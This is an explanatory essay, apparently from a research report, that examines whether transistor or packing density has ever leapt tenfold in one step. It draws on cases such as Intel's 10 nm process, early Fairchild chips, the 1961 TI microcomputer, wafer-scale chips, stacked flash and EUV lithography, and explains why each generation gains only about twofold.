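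The target required several new techniques at the same time. The most basic was self-aligned quadruple patterning, a way of making lines four times as closely spaced as the ones the factory prints. AnandTech describes how Intel used it for the fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry the current in a transistor:

1. Engineers print sacrificial lines at a pitch of 136 nm.
2. They coat the sides of each line and remove the line itself. Two thin walls now stand where there was one line, at a pitch of 68 nm.
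3. They use these walls as a template for a second sacrificial layer and repeat the procedure, which gives a pitch of 34 nm.

The second round needs no extra exposure to light, but it adds three etching steps and one deposition step, each of which takes time and can introduce defects. Intel used the same method for its finest metal wires, which have a pitch of 36 nm. Dick James, an outside analyst, had expected Intel to use it only for the fins and had thought that using it for the wires would be "really ambitious" (James 2017, *Intel Unveils More 10nm Details*).

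One of the two layout changes let neighbouring logic cells at 10 nm share a single dummy gate, an inactive gate that separates them. In the 14 nm process each cell ended in its own dummy gate, so there were two between neighbouring cells. James explained that the older layout covered the ends of the fins and kept the transistors at the edge of a cell the same as those in the middle. With a single dummy gate, small misalignments between layers can make the edge transistors behave differently.

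Intel's other change was to move the gate contact, which carries voltage to the gate, directly on top of the working part of the transistor. The contact had always sat to one side, and moving it let the cells become shorter. In its new position, it has to fit between the source and drain contacts without touching either. AnandTech cited reports that the new contact was less reliable than Intel had expected. It concluded from its own conversations that the design seemed to work at low power or at very high power, but not in between.

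Intel also replaced copper with cobalt in the thinnest wires. Copper needs a lining to keep it in place, and the lining does not shrink as fast as the wire, so a very thin wire contains little copper. Cobalt has almost four times the resistivity of copper, but it needs a lining of only 1 nm. Because the gates and the lowest wires repeated at different intervals, Intel also designed two versions of every logic cell so that design software could always find one that lined up. Intel estimated that this could save another 5–10% of the area, depending on the design.

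In March 2017 Mistry said that the process was on track to enter production in the second half of the year. That September Intel showed a finished wafer in China. Its engineers presented the process at a conference in December, and MacSurfer's *IEDM 2017* (2017) noted that the work had taken longer than expected. The first product was a small two-core processor with its built-in graphics switched off, which came out in a Lenovo laptop sold in China. The chip's small size and disabled graphics are signs of low yield, because a small chip is less likely to contain a defect and a manufacturer can still sell a chip with faulty graphics by disabling them.

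In April 2018 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors that 10 nm yields were improving too slowly and moved volume production to 2019. He blamed the ambitious density target and the number of patterning passes it required. On Intel's usual two-year schedule, 10 nm would have followed 14 nm in 2016, so the delay was about three years.

The delay more than cancelled the benefit of the larger step. A 2.7-fold gain from 2014 to 2019 is a doubling every 42 months, or every 51 months on the 2018 figures. Both are slower than the 33-month average that Burg and Ausubel measured for the four decades to 2013. Intel's own projections, which AnandTech reproduces, also showed lower transistor performance for the first two versions of 10 nm than for 14 nm++.

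TSMC achieved a similar increase in density in two smaller steps. *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (Merritt, 2017) reports Intel's March 2017 estimate that the 10 nm processes TSMC and Samsung already had in production were about half as dense as its own. TSMC followed in 2018 with a 7 nm process at about 91 million transistors per square millimetre. This was 10% less dense than Intel's 10 nm process but entered volume production a year earlier.

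Intel's 10 nm process is only one case, so it does not prove that large steps always fail. Intel made so many changes at once that outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the low yield. Better equipment might also have prevented some of the problems. Intel adopted extreme ultraviolet lithography only with Intel 4, where it simplified the process and improved yield, according to a company page about Intel's process names. Still, 10 nm is the best-documented attempt at a larger step than usual, and its 2.7-fold target was only about a quarter of a tenfold gain.

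### Intel's processes from 1971 to 2004

Intel's published densities begin with 90 nm, so earlier steps have to be estimated from line widths and the densities of finished chips. An Intel poster on processor history gives line widths of 10 micrometres for the 4004 of 1971, Intel's first microprocessor, 1.5 micrometres for the 386 of 1985 and 0.25 micrometres for the Pentium III of 1999. If density rises with the square of the reduction in line width, it grew 44-fold in the first 14 years and 36-fold in the next 14, doubling every 31 and 32 months respectively. Both are close to Burg and Ausubel's figure of 33 months.

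Each period contained several generations, so neither total could include a hundredfold step in a single generation. A tenfold step is harder to rule out from these totals, but it would have required Intel to cut line widths to less than a third of their previous size in one generation.

According to Burg and Ausubel's fit, density rose only eightfold between the plateaus of the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, so no generation in between can have gained tenfold. Density then rose 11-fold by the next plateau in the mid-1990s. A tenfold generation during that decade would have left a gain of only 10% for all the others combined. The rise in the late 1990s was larger, about 20-fold, but the minimum transistor footprint shrank steadily in those years, which rules out a jump.

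### Did the fast growth of the 1960s hide a leap?

An overlooked leap is most likely in the 1960s, because density was growing fastest then and the data include only a few products for each year. Manufacturers did not yet divide their processes into numbered generations, so the nearest equivalent to a new generation is the step from one record-setting chip to the next.

The chips behind Moore's law allow a rough test. David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, identified them from a handwritten note by Moore and a photograph that a colleague took for one of his talks in 1967. *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts* (Laws, 2019) and EEJournal describe seven Fairchild devices. The first five match the points on Moore's 1965 graph, and the last two came later.

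| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Multiple of the previous device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | – |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 7.0 |
| 1963 | Half shift register | 18 | 2.6 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop | 34 | 1.9 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 1.7 |
| 1966 | Four-bit shift register | 125 | 2.2 |
| 1967 | Gate array | about 264 | 2.1 |

The largest rise is sevenfold, from the single transistor to the logic gate, and it took three years. After 1962 no step in the table exceeds 2.6-fold. Even the number of components took about seven years to grow a hundredfold.

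These are counts, and density also depends on chip area. For density to have risen tenfold between 1959 and 1962, the logic gate would have had to fit on a chip 30% smaller than the transistor's, but chips were generally growing. Moore estimated that chip area grew 20-fold over 16 years. At a constant rate, that is a factor of 1.75 in three years, so density would have risen about fourfold. This assumes chips grew at the long-run average rate in the first three years, which they may not have.

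The single transistor is also a poor starting point. Fairchild sold early units to IBM to drive the magnetic memory of an aircraft computer. The device was rated for 150 milliamperes and 60 volts, and it had to be large enough to carry that current. Comparing it with the tiny transistors of a logic gate therefore mixes progress in manufacturing with a change of purpose.

Component counts also don't show gains in density between chips of equal complexity. For 1963, the photograph shows a chip with 33 components, not the 18-component chip Moore probably used. In his note, Moore wrote "coarse" beside this chip and "fine" beside the 1964 chip, which has 34 components. Laws suggests that Moore may have picked the pair to show how finer lithography shrinks a chip without changing its complexity. If so, density rose while the component count barely changed, but probably not by a factor of ten. A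 tenfold increase would have required line widths to shrink more than threefold in about a year, and Moore reported only a fivefold reduction in the 14 years from 1961 to 1975.

Burg and Ausubel's fitted curve supports the same conclusion. The growth rates of its first two waves, which cover the period up to the early 1970s, are 0.72 and 0.80 a year. At the higher rate, density rises 2.2-fold in one year and tenfold in 2.9 years, so it may have grown tenfold in about three years at the start of the 1960s. A smooth curve could hide a jump between two neighbouring records, though the good fit makes a very large one unlikely. Nothing in these data suggests a tenfold rise in a single step, and a hundredfold step would be hard to reconcile with any of them.

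### Gaps in the data

Burg and Ausubel found only unofficial estimates of transistor counts and areas for Intel chips since 2014, and could not confirm them. Without official figures, growth is hard to measure precisely, but a leap could hardly have been missed, because the total growth since then is too small. Density rose only 15-fold from the densest Intel chip of 2013 to Apple's A14 of 2020. If one generation in those seven years had gained tenfold, all the others together would have gained only 1.5-fold. TSMC's footprints alone rule that out, since they shrank fourfold between 16 nm and 5 nm, with no single step greater than twofold. The most generous estimate of total growth in TSMC's logic density since 2020 is 2.3-fold.

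Most of the densities in this comparison come from the manufacturers, who benefit from reporting high numbers. Their figures are uncertain by tens of per cent. Intel's two values for 14 nm differ by 19%, and press estimates for TSMC's 5 nm process were 24% higher than the density Angstronomics measured. Errors of this size can change which Intel process holds the record, but they are too small to turn a 2.7-fold gain into a tenfold one.

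Laboratory devices are a more likely source of false leaps. In 2017 IBM announced a research chip for the "5 nm" generation with a reported 600 million transistors per square millimetre. That was about twelve times the density of the 10 nm processes TSMC and Samsung then had in production, if Intel's estimate for its rivals was right. But IBM did not manufacture the chip in volume, and TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020 reached only 137.6 million by Bohr's formula. IBM's figure is much closer to the 700 million minimum footprints that fit on a square millimetre of TSMC's process, so it probably measured the finest pattern IBM could make rather than the density of working logic.

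## Have leaps occurred by other measures of how tightly circuits are packed?

Leaps have occurred, but only by some measures. A computer that Texas Instruments built from integrated circuits in 1961 took up about 1/150 of the volume of an equivalent machine made from separate parts, but it was only about nine times as dense as the most compact assemblies of the time. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip of 2019 had 56 times the area of the largest graphics processor, but about the same number of transistors per square millimetre. Flash memory became steadily denser once manufacturers began to stack its cells, with no jump at the change from flat to stacked chips.

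### From separate parts to integrated circuits

Until about 1960, engineers built electronic equipment by wiring together transistors, resistors and capacitors, each in its own case. An integrated circuit combines these components in one piece of semiconductor. The US Air Force wanted such circuits mainly because its equipment kept failing. The B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War, and any part or soldered joint could break. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from the mid-1960s, calls reliability the most important problem and miniaturisation a lesser one.

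To demonstrate the new circuits, Texas Instruments built two computers with identical functions, one from separate parts and one from integrated circuits. According to the company brochure *A Microminiature Computer*, 587 circuits in the smaller machine did the work of 8,500 transistors, diodes, resistors and capacitors in the larger one. The small computer occupied 6.3 cubic inches (about 100 cubic centimetres) and weighed 10 ounces. The large one occupied 1,000 cubic inches and weighed 480 ounces, according to a description quoted in *Texas Instruments Delivers the First Integrated Circuit Computer*. It therefore had 159 times the volume, which the company rounded down to 150, and 48 times the weight.

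The 6.3 cubic inches exclude the power supply, which was in a separate control unit with the keys and display. The same control unit could run either computer, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but a complete working system shrank by much less than 150-fold.

Engineers of the time measured packing in parts per cubic foot because they were comparing three-dimensional assemblies. The large computer had about 15,000 parts per cubic foot. The small one had the equivalent of 2.3 million, counting each circuit as the separate parts it replaced.

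However, the large computer was a poor basis for comparison, because nobody had tried hard to make it small. Two years before the demonstration, Horton and Smith (1959) reviewed the field for the Air Force in *Survey of Microminiaturization of Electronic Equipment*. They put ordinary "subminiature" equipment at 25,000 to 35,000 parts per cubic foot, around twice as dense as Texas Instruments' large machine.

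Two other techniques packed separate parts far more tightly. In one, engineers stacked ordinary components close together, welded them to nickel ribbon and sealed the module. Manufacturers already used this method in missile guidance computers. The other was the Army's micromodule, which the electronics company RCA was developing. RCA mounted each component on a ceramic wafer about a third of an inch square, stacked the wafers, connected them with wires along the edges and set the stack in resin.

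| Compared with | Parts per cubic foot | Gain of the 1961 computer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its twin made from separate parts | about 15,000 | 159-fold | arithmetic from *Texas Instruments Delivers the First Integrated Circuit Computer* |
| Ordinary subminiature equipment | 25,000–35,000 | 67- to 93-fold | Horton and Smith |
| Micromodules with their connections | about 250,000 (expected) | 9-fold | Horton and Smith |
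| Welded modules | up to 260,000 | 9-fold | Horton and Smith |

An Air Force buyer replacing ordinary equipment would have gained nearly a hundredfold in density. Compact modules are the better baseline for judging whether integration packed circuits more tightly than the best existing method, and against them the gain falls to about ninefold. That could be an underestimate, because the figure for welded modules may leave out the wiring between them. Electronic Design's *Micromin Digital Computer Uses Semiconductor Net* (1961) gives the volume of each of the small computer's 47 modules as about 0.057 cubic inches. Counting only the modules, the computer had about 5.5 million parts per cubic foot. This is 21 times the density of welded modules but only nine times that of micromodules, which reached 600,000 parts per cubic foot without the connections between them.

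### Why the finished equipment shrank less than the circuits

Texas Instruments made each circuit from a small bar of semiconductor whose regions acted as transistors, resistors and capacitors. The company told Horton and Smith that this could pack the equivalent of 30 million parts into a cubic foot, before allowing for interconnections. Each of the 1961 circuits measured 0.25 by 0.125 by 0.03 inches in its sealed package and replaced 14 or 15 parts on average, which works out at 27 million parts per cubic foot.

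The finished computer was less than a tenth as dense as that. Its 587 packaged circuits filled 0.55 cubic inches, or 9% of its volume. Workers welded the circuits into stacks of 8 to 16 and sealed each stack to make a module. The modules filled only 43% of the machine. The remaining space presumably went to wiring and supports.

Other early equipment shrank by very different amounts. According to Air Force Systems Command, a communications receiver with integrated circuits was 35 times smaller and lighter than a comparable transistor version. The Martac 420, a computer that checked missiles before launch, shrank only to three eighths of its previous size, a 2.7-fold gain. William Hamlin of Fairchild reported this in a 1963 magazine article, reproduced in RF Cafe's *Microelectronics Circa 1963*.

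Packaging explains part of the difference. The Martac used Fairchild circuits, which came in round metal cans 0.3 inches across and 0.2 inches high. Each can had about 15 times the volume of a Texas Instruments package. One of the chips in these cans, with 9 transistors and 14 resistors, was 0.07 inches square, so the can covered about 14 times the area of the chip. The Martac also kept 5,000 of its original 20,000 parts, since its designers had integrated the logic but left much of the rest unchanged.

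The early circuits were also expensive. Texas Instruments' first commercial one, a flip-flop, cost $450 in March 1960, according to the Computer History Museum's *1958*. At that price, 587 circuits would have cost about $264,000, though the company presumably did not value its own parts at the sale price. Even in mass production, the company expected the materials to cost two to five times as much as those for a conventional circuit.

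Military and space programmes paid these prices because they valued reliability and low weight. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo guidance computer used about 4,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, which comes to $80,000 to $120,000 per computer. A 1965 article on RF Cafe projected that the average price of an integrated circuit would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970. At that rate, the price would halve about every 19 months, a fast but gradual decline. The rise in packing density came years before integrated circuits were cheap enough for most buyers.

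### Chips as large as a wafer

Equipment makers have to package the chips cut from a wafer and wire them together again. Leaving the wafer whole would avoid much of this work and much of the space that the packages and wiring take up. The idea is nearly as old as the integrated circuit. The Computer History Museum has an experimental "wafer-scale" circuit that Texas Instruments built in about 1966 for an IBM project, again with Air Force money.

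Defects are the main obstacle. Suppose a wafer has room for 100 blocks of circuitry, each with a 90% chance of working. If the manufacturer cuts the blocks apart, it can sell about 90 of them. If it leaves the wafer whole and needs every block to work, the chance of success is 0.9 to the 100th power, or about one in 38,000.

Spare circuits improve these odds. If a wafer has 120 blocks and needs any 100 of them, it works as long as no more than 20 are faulty, which happens about 99% of the time on the same assumptions. After manufacture, engineers test the blocks and set the connections to bypass the faulty ones. The example assumes that defects affect blocks independently, that any spare can replace any faulty block and that the connections themselves work. A sixth of the blocks are spares, so the wafer has fewer useful transistors per square millimetre than a perfect one without spares.

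Gene Amdahl, a mainframe computer designer, founded Trilogy Systems in 1979 to put this idea into practice. IBM's mainframes used modules that each held about 100 small chips. Trilogy planned to replace each module with a complete wafer 2.5 inches across, according to The Chip Letter's *Wafer Scale*. TechRadar's *Before Cerebras there was Amdahl* says the prototype would need just 40 of these "macrochips", with extra circuits to work around damaged regions.

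Trilogy never built the computer. *Gene Amdahl Fights to Salvage a Wreck* (Magnet, 1986) dates the company's downfall to 1984 and reports that the project used up most of the $230 million investors had put in. The Chip Letter puts the total raised at more than $275 million. Electronic Design's *Gene Myron Amdahl* says the difficulty was cost.

Even if Trilogy had succeeded, its transistors would not have been any smaller. It would have saved space by removing the gaps between IBM's chips, much as Texas Instruments had by removing the cases and leads around separate parts. A mainframe might have become much more compact while the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon stayed the same.

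Cerebras, founded in 2015, made the idea work with an AI processor. Its first chip, announced in 2019, had 1.2 trillion transistors and 56 times the area of the largest graphics processor. Each area the size of a graphics processor therefore held about 21 billion transistors, roughly as many as Nvidia's largest processor of the time, so density was almost unchanged. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* reports that Burg and Ausubel cited the chip as an example of the latest wave of progress, but points out that the increase was in the chip's size.

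This design works well with spare circuits. Cerebras divided the wafer into 400,000 processing cores of about 3 million transistors each, so a defect that disables one core removes only 1/400,000 of the chip's computing capacity. Because the cores are small and identical, they can also replace one another easily, while a conventional processor has many different parts and needs a suitable spare for each.

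Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, gave The Next Platform a similar explanation. He said Amdahl had tried to put a design he already liked on a whole wafer, while Cerebras chose its design for the wafer from the start. He also credited better manufacturing. Feldman had a commercial interest in this account, but it fits the defect calculations.

The size of the advance depends heavily on what one counts. eeNews Europe gives Cerebras's chip 78 times as many cores as the largest graphics processor and 3,000 times as much on-chip memory. The number of cores is a poor measure because cores vary in size. The memory figure exaggerates the advance because graphics processors keep most of their memory on separate chips. Per unit of area, Cerebras's chip had about 54 times as much on-chip memory (3,000 ÷ 56). That difference reflects how much of the wafer the designers gave to memory and doesn't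 show whether the memory cells were smaller.

### Stacked flash memory

Flash memory keeps data in phones and solid-state drives when the power is off. Each cell is a transistor that traps electric charge, and the amount of charge represents one or more bits. Until 2013, manufacturers made commercial flash chips with a single layer of cells and increased density mainly by shrinking the cells. Smaller cells held fewer electrons and interfered more with their neighbours, so manufacturers began stacking cells in layers.

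Building a stack one finished layer at a time would repeat the most expensive steps for every layer. Flash manufacturers avoid this with a different sequence:

1. They coat the wafer with many thin films, alternating between two materials.
2. They etch narrow, deep holes down through many films at once.
3. They line each hole with a film that traps charge and then with silicon, which carries the current.
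4. They make every second film into a conductor that acts as a gate. A memory cell forms wherever a hole passes through one of these gates.

One printed pattern of holes produces memory cells on every layer the holes pass through. This works because the cells are all alike and connect in simple vertical strings. Logic transistors need varied wiring, so manufacturers cannot stack them in the same way.

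The first stacked chips, in 2013, had a couple of dozen layers but stored only slightly more bits per square millimetre than the best flat ones. Each hole had to be wide enough for several films around its channel, so a stacked cell covered a much larger area than a flat one, which cancelled most of the gain from the extra layers. With cells as small as those of the last flat chips, the stacked chips would have been more than twenty times as dense, enough to pass the weaker test for a leap.

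The large gains came later, as manufacturers added layers. The best chips of 2025 and 2026 have a few hundred layers, over ten times as many as the first stacked chips. Many also store three or four bits in each cell, where the first stored two. Together, these changes have raised the number of bits per square millimetre perhaps twenty- to thirtyfold in about twelve years. That is a doubling every two and a half to three years, close to the long-run pace for processors. Stacking let flash memory keep improving at about this pace after it had become difficult to shrink the cells.

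This gain is smaller when measured in transistors instead of bits. A cell that stores four bits is still one transistor, so going from two bits per cell to four doubles a chip's capacity without making its transistors any denser.

### What the large gains have in common

Only the 1961 computer shows a gain in packing density of at least a hundredfold, and only when compared with its loosely built twin. That ratio is hard to compare with a rise in transistor density because it refers to volume, not area. If every length shrinks by the same factor, a 159-fold reduction in volume requires lengths to shrink only 5.4-fold, which would raise the number of parts per unit area 29-fold. On the same assumption, a ninefold gain by volume is equivalent to just over fourfold by area.

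Cerebras's 56-fold increase is large, but it is an increase in chip area rather than density. It is hard to repeat because a chip cannot be larger than the wafer it is made on. Flash memory became much denser, but over many generations.

In both cases of a large sudden gain, engineers changed how much silicon they put in one piece and did not need smaller transistors. Horton and Smith described one route to smaller equipment as removing the "bulky, inert, and nonfunctional" coverings of individual parts. This can bring a large gain at once if the coverings take up most of the space, as they did in 1950s equipment. But once the components share a piece of silicon, they have no separate cases left to remove.

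Modern logic has much less wiring space and other layout overhead left to remove. Even if designers could eliminate all of it from TSMC's "5 nm" logic cells, density would rise only about fivefold. A tenfold gain on a flat chip would also require smaller transistor footprints.

Horton and Smith did find one project that aimed at a true leap in components per unit area. At the Stanford Research Institute, one scientist and one technician planned to draw circuits with an electron beam, which could in theory place 100 million parts on a square inch, or about 155,000 per square millimetre. Burg and Ausubel's fitted curve for commercial chips does not reach that density until the late 1990s. The industry got there through ordinary improvements, nearly four decades after researchers had identified a possible route to very small components in 1959.

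## Why does each generation gain only about a factor of two?

For each new generation, engineers have to print finer patterns, make more transistors without making more faults, carry away the heat and keep the price low enough for customers to buy the chips. A big advance in one of these adds little density if the others don't improve too. The clearest example is EUV lithography, which improved the resolution of a single exposure about 12-fold by area. Yet TSMC's first three processes that used it were only 1.15 to 1.8 times as dense as the company's original 7 nm process, even by TSMC's own figures.

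### How finely light can print

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask, a plate that carries one layer of the circuit, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called resist. Light spreads as it travels from the mask to the wafer, which blurs the image. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, gives the smallest printable feature as:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

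The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the angle of the illumination, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. For a row of parallel lines, the smallest feature is the width of one line, or half the pitch.

Before EUV, the best machines used 193 nm light and had an aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Even at the lowest possible k1, the narrowest lines they could print in one exposure were 36 nm wide (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35), a pitch of 71 nm. The first EUV production machines use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33. imec's *High-NA EUVL* puts their limit in volume production at about 13 nm, a pitch of 26 nm, which implies a k1 of 0.32.

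Over the long run, resolution and density have improved at almost the same rate. *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, a set of slides by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues from ASML and the optics company Zeiss, reports that resolution improved by two orders of magnitude in 35 years. A hundredfold reduction in length is a 10,000-fold reduction in area, which would double density every 32 months. Burg and Ausubel's density series doubled every 33 months. The ASML figure is a round number, so the close match is partly luck.

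The same slides list the wavelengths the industry has used: 436, 365, 248, 193 and 13.5 nm. The first three changes each shortened the wavelength by less than a third, while the fourth, to EUV, shortened it 14-fold. If a better printing tool could cause a leap in density by itself, EUV should have done so.

### Where EUV's twelvefold gain went

The optics cancelled much of the gain from the shorter wavelength. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines focus it with mirrors, and the first mirror systems had an aperture only a quarter as large as that of the best lenses. The older machines had water between the lens and the wafer, which had raised their aperture by 45%. The table shows the improvement at each stage from the light source to the finished logic circuit, comparing TSMC's 7 nm process, which did not use EUV, with its 5 nm process, which did.

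| Quantity | Before EUV | With EUV | Improvement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm | 14-fold | imec |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 | 4-fold worse | ASML; imec |
| Narrowest line in one exposure, k1 = 0.25 | 36 nm | 10 nm | 3.5-fold (12-fold by area) | arithmetic from ASML and imec |
| Metal pitch | 40 nm | 28 nm | 1.43-fold | Angstronomics |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 51 nm | 1.12-fold | Angstronomics |
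| Height of a logic cell | 240 nm | 210 nm | 1.14-fold | Angstronomics |
| Logic density, millions per mm² | 90.6 | 137.6 | 1.52-fold | Angstronomics |

TSMC introduced EUV cautiously. AnandTech's *TSMC* reported that N7+, a second version of the 7 nm process, would use EUV on only four non-critical layers, mostly to speed up production and to learn how to run the machines. N7+ was 15–20% denser than the original, according to TSMC (2019). A third version, sold as "6 nm", had 18% more logic density than the original. The 5 nm process used EUV on many layers, and TSMC claimed a 1.8-fold gain in logic density over 7 nm, but the measured gain was 1.52-fold.

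The comparison with a single exposure exaggerates what EUV could add, because chipmakers had stopped relying on single exposures years earlier. TSMC's 7 nm process already had a metal pitch of 40 nm, far below the 71 nm limit, thanks to multiple patterning, the family of methods that Intel used for its 10 nm process. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, noted that manufacturers had used 193 nm light down to the 14 nm generation, helped by masks with deliberately distorted patterns that cancel out some of the blur.

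EUV could shrink the pitch from 40 nm to 26 nm at best, a 1.5-fold reduction, or 2.4-fold by area. TSMC took most of the available reduction in metal pitch and also used EUV to simplify manufacturing. Its page on the 6 nm process lists fewer masks, a shorter production cycle and better yield among the benefits.

Finer printing did little to shrink the gate pitch, which at 51 nm is almost twice the smallest pitch an EUV machine can print. According to Angstronomics, the gate pitch depends on the length of the gate, the width of the electrical contact, the width of the insulating spacers between them and the gaps between neighbouring cells. Shrinking these parts too far makes the transistor leak or raises its resistance.

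The cells did not get much shorter either, although the metal pitch fell by 30%. TSMC used some of the saved height to run five signal wires through each cell instead of four. Its method of isolating neighbouring cells also needed extra contacts under the power lines. Together, the smaller gate pitch and cell height raised density only 1.28-fold. The remaining factor of 1.19 came from placing one dummy gate between cells instead of two, as Intel had already done at 10 nm.

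EUV's slow development also spread its effect over time. imec counts ten years between installing the first pre-production machines and the start of volume production. Chipmakers could not wait that long for better resolution, so they got part of the improvement in other ways, and EUV then replaced methods that were reaching their limits. The same could happen with any new machine that takes a decade to perfect.

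The next improvement in printing is about the usual size. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* describes machines with an aperture of 0.55 and a resolution of 8 nm, which is 2.6 times finer by area than 13 nm. But the depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the aperture, so the resist has to be thinner than 20 nm. The new optics also expose only half as much of the wafer at a time, so designers of large chips may have to stitch two exposures together.

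### More transistors, more chances of a fault

Yield falls exponentially with the number of fatal faults. If these occur at random, the share of chips that work is:

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. A chip of 1 square centimetre with 0.105 fatal defects per square centimetre has a yield of 90%.

The effect of a density leap on yield depends on how it changes D. Smaller specks of dust can ruin smaller features, and some faults arise in the features themselves, so more features mean more faults. D and the yield would stay the same if every fatal defect were a speck large enough to ruin any circuit it landed on. The table assumes that the number of faults per transistor stays constant and the chip stays the same size.

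| Transistors per chip | Average fatal faults per chip | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.105 | 90% |
| 2 times | 0.21 | 81% |
| 10 times | 1.05 | 35% |
| 100 times | 10.5 | 0.003% |

Engineers can reverse the fall in the share of working chips from 90% to 81% over a generation by finding and removing the causes of faults. A hundredfold rise in transistors per chip would leave almost no working chips. To return to 90%, they would have to cut the number of faults per transistor a hundredfold.

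Current production is already very clean. If Apple's A14, with 11.8 billion transistors, had a yield of 90%, its process would cause one fatal fault per 112 billion transistors. To match that yield, a chip of the same size with a hundred times as many transistors could have only one fatal fault per 11 trillion. Angstronomics estimates that an entire 5 nm wafer holds close to 10 trillion transistors, so at that rate a whole wafer today would have about one fatal fault.

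A manufacturer could avoid this problem by making smaller chips. A chip with the same 11.8 billion transistors on a hundredth of the area would still have a yield of 90%, and spare circuits could make some of the larger designs usable despite defects. Yield therefore limits the number of transistors on a working chip more directly than it limits density. But low yield would still remove much of the reason for a leap, since customers could not buy large processors made with the new process.

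Shorter wavelengths also create new faults. A photon of EUV light carries 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose of energy contains a fourteenth as many photons. If the feature also has a twelfth of the area, it receives about 170 times fewer photons. Photons arrive at random, and the typical variation in their number is the square root of the average. Reducing the average from 100,000 photons to 570 would therefore raise the typical variation from 0.3% to 4%. imec attributes some random printing faults to this effect, including broken lines, missing contacts and tiny bridges between neighbouring wires.

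TSMC has kept yields under control by taking modest steps. According to the company, N7+ matched the yield of the original 7 nm process, which had by then been in volume production for more than a year. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* reports TSMC saying that defects at 5 nm were falling much like those at 7 nm. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own products, but they fit the contrast with Intel's larger and less successful step at 10 nm.

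### Heat

Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could pack transistors more tightly and run them faster without producing more heat per unit area. The power of a switching transistor is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. Dennard scaling follows from this formula if engineers reduce every length and the voltage by the same factor, s:

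1. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator under it. The area falls by s² and the thickness by s, so the capacitance falls by s.
2. The charge needed to switch the transistor is C × V, which falls by s². The current falls only by s, so switching takes 1/s of the time and the clock can run s times faster.
3. Power per transistor therefore changes by (1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1/s².
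4. Each transistor also occupies 1/s² of its former area, so heat per unit area stays the same.

An ordinary generation has s = 1.4, which doubles density and raises the clock speed by 40% without changing the heat per unit area.

The rule failed because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor switches on at its threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to exceed this by a safety margin. But even a switched-off transistor leaks a little current, and at room temperature the leakage rises at least tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold. Cutting the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would raise leakage about 2,000-fold. The insulator under the gate had also thinned to a few atoms, and current was starting to pass through it. Markov reports that supply voltages settled between 0.5 and 2 volts. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because its heat required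 awkward cooling.

Without lower voltages, a leap would make chips much hotter. The table shows what happens if every length shrinks tenfold.

| | Voltage falls tenfold | Voltage and clock unchanged | Voltage unchanged, clock tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 100 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| Capacitance of each | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Clock frequency | 10 times | 1 | 10 times |
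| Power of each transistor | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Heat per unit area | 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

The first column would require a 1-volt chip to run at 0.1 volts, half the minimum of about 0.2 volts that Markov gives for conventional circuits. In the second column, a 100-watt chip would give off 1,000 watts from the same area. Designers could prevent this by keeping nine tenths of the transistors idle or by running them all at a tenth of the clock speed. Either way, the chip would do about ten times as much switching per second as before, despite having a hundred times as many transistors.

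Heat is much easier to manage in a normal generation. At fixed voltage and clock speed, doubling density raises heat per unit area by only 40%, and better transistors can offset some of that. TSMC claims that its 7 nm process has three times the logic density of its 16 nm process and uses 55% less power. If both figures apply to the same circuit, heat per unit area rose by 35% over two generations (3 × 0.45 = 1.35).

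The end of Dennard scaling therefore explains why clock speeds stopped rising better than it explains the size of density gains. The minimum transistor footprint kept shrinking for more than a decade afterwards, only slightly more slowly than before. Chipmakers could still print more transistors, but heat made each additional one less useful.

### Wires and atoms

Transistors need wires to connect them, and wires get worse as they shrink. A wire's delay is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance, and its resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area. If a wire becomes ten times shorter, narrower and thinner, its resistance rises tenfold and its capacitance falls tenfold, so its delay stays the same. But a wire that must still cross the whole chip keeps its length. With a hundredth of the cross-sectional area, it has a hundred times the resistance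 and about the same capacitance, so signals take about a hundred times as long.

Chipmakers have avoided the worst of this by making only the lowest layers of wiring very fine. The thick upper layers carry signals over long distances. According to Markov, wiring grew from four layers with equal pitch in 2000 to 16 layers whose pitches differed by a factor of up to 32. Designers also add extra gates, called repeaters, along the long wires to strengthen the signal. Markov estimated that repeaters made up 50–80% of all gates in high-performance chips, so much of the gain in transistor numbers went into compensating for poor wires.

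Short wires also limit density directly. Angstronomics calls the lowest metal layers the largest bottleneck in making logic cells shorter. It expected that TSMC could build an even smaller 3 nm cell, with one fin for each type of transistor, but that the wires would be too thin to serve many designs well.

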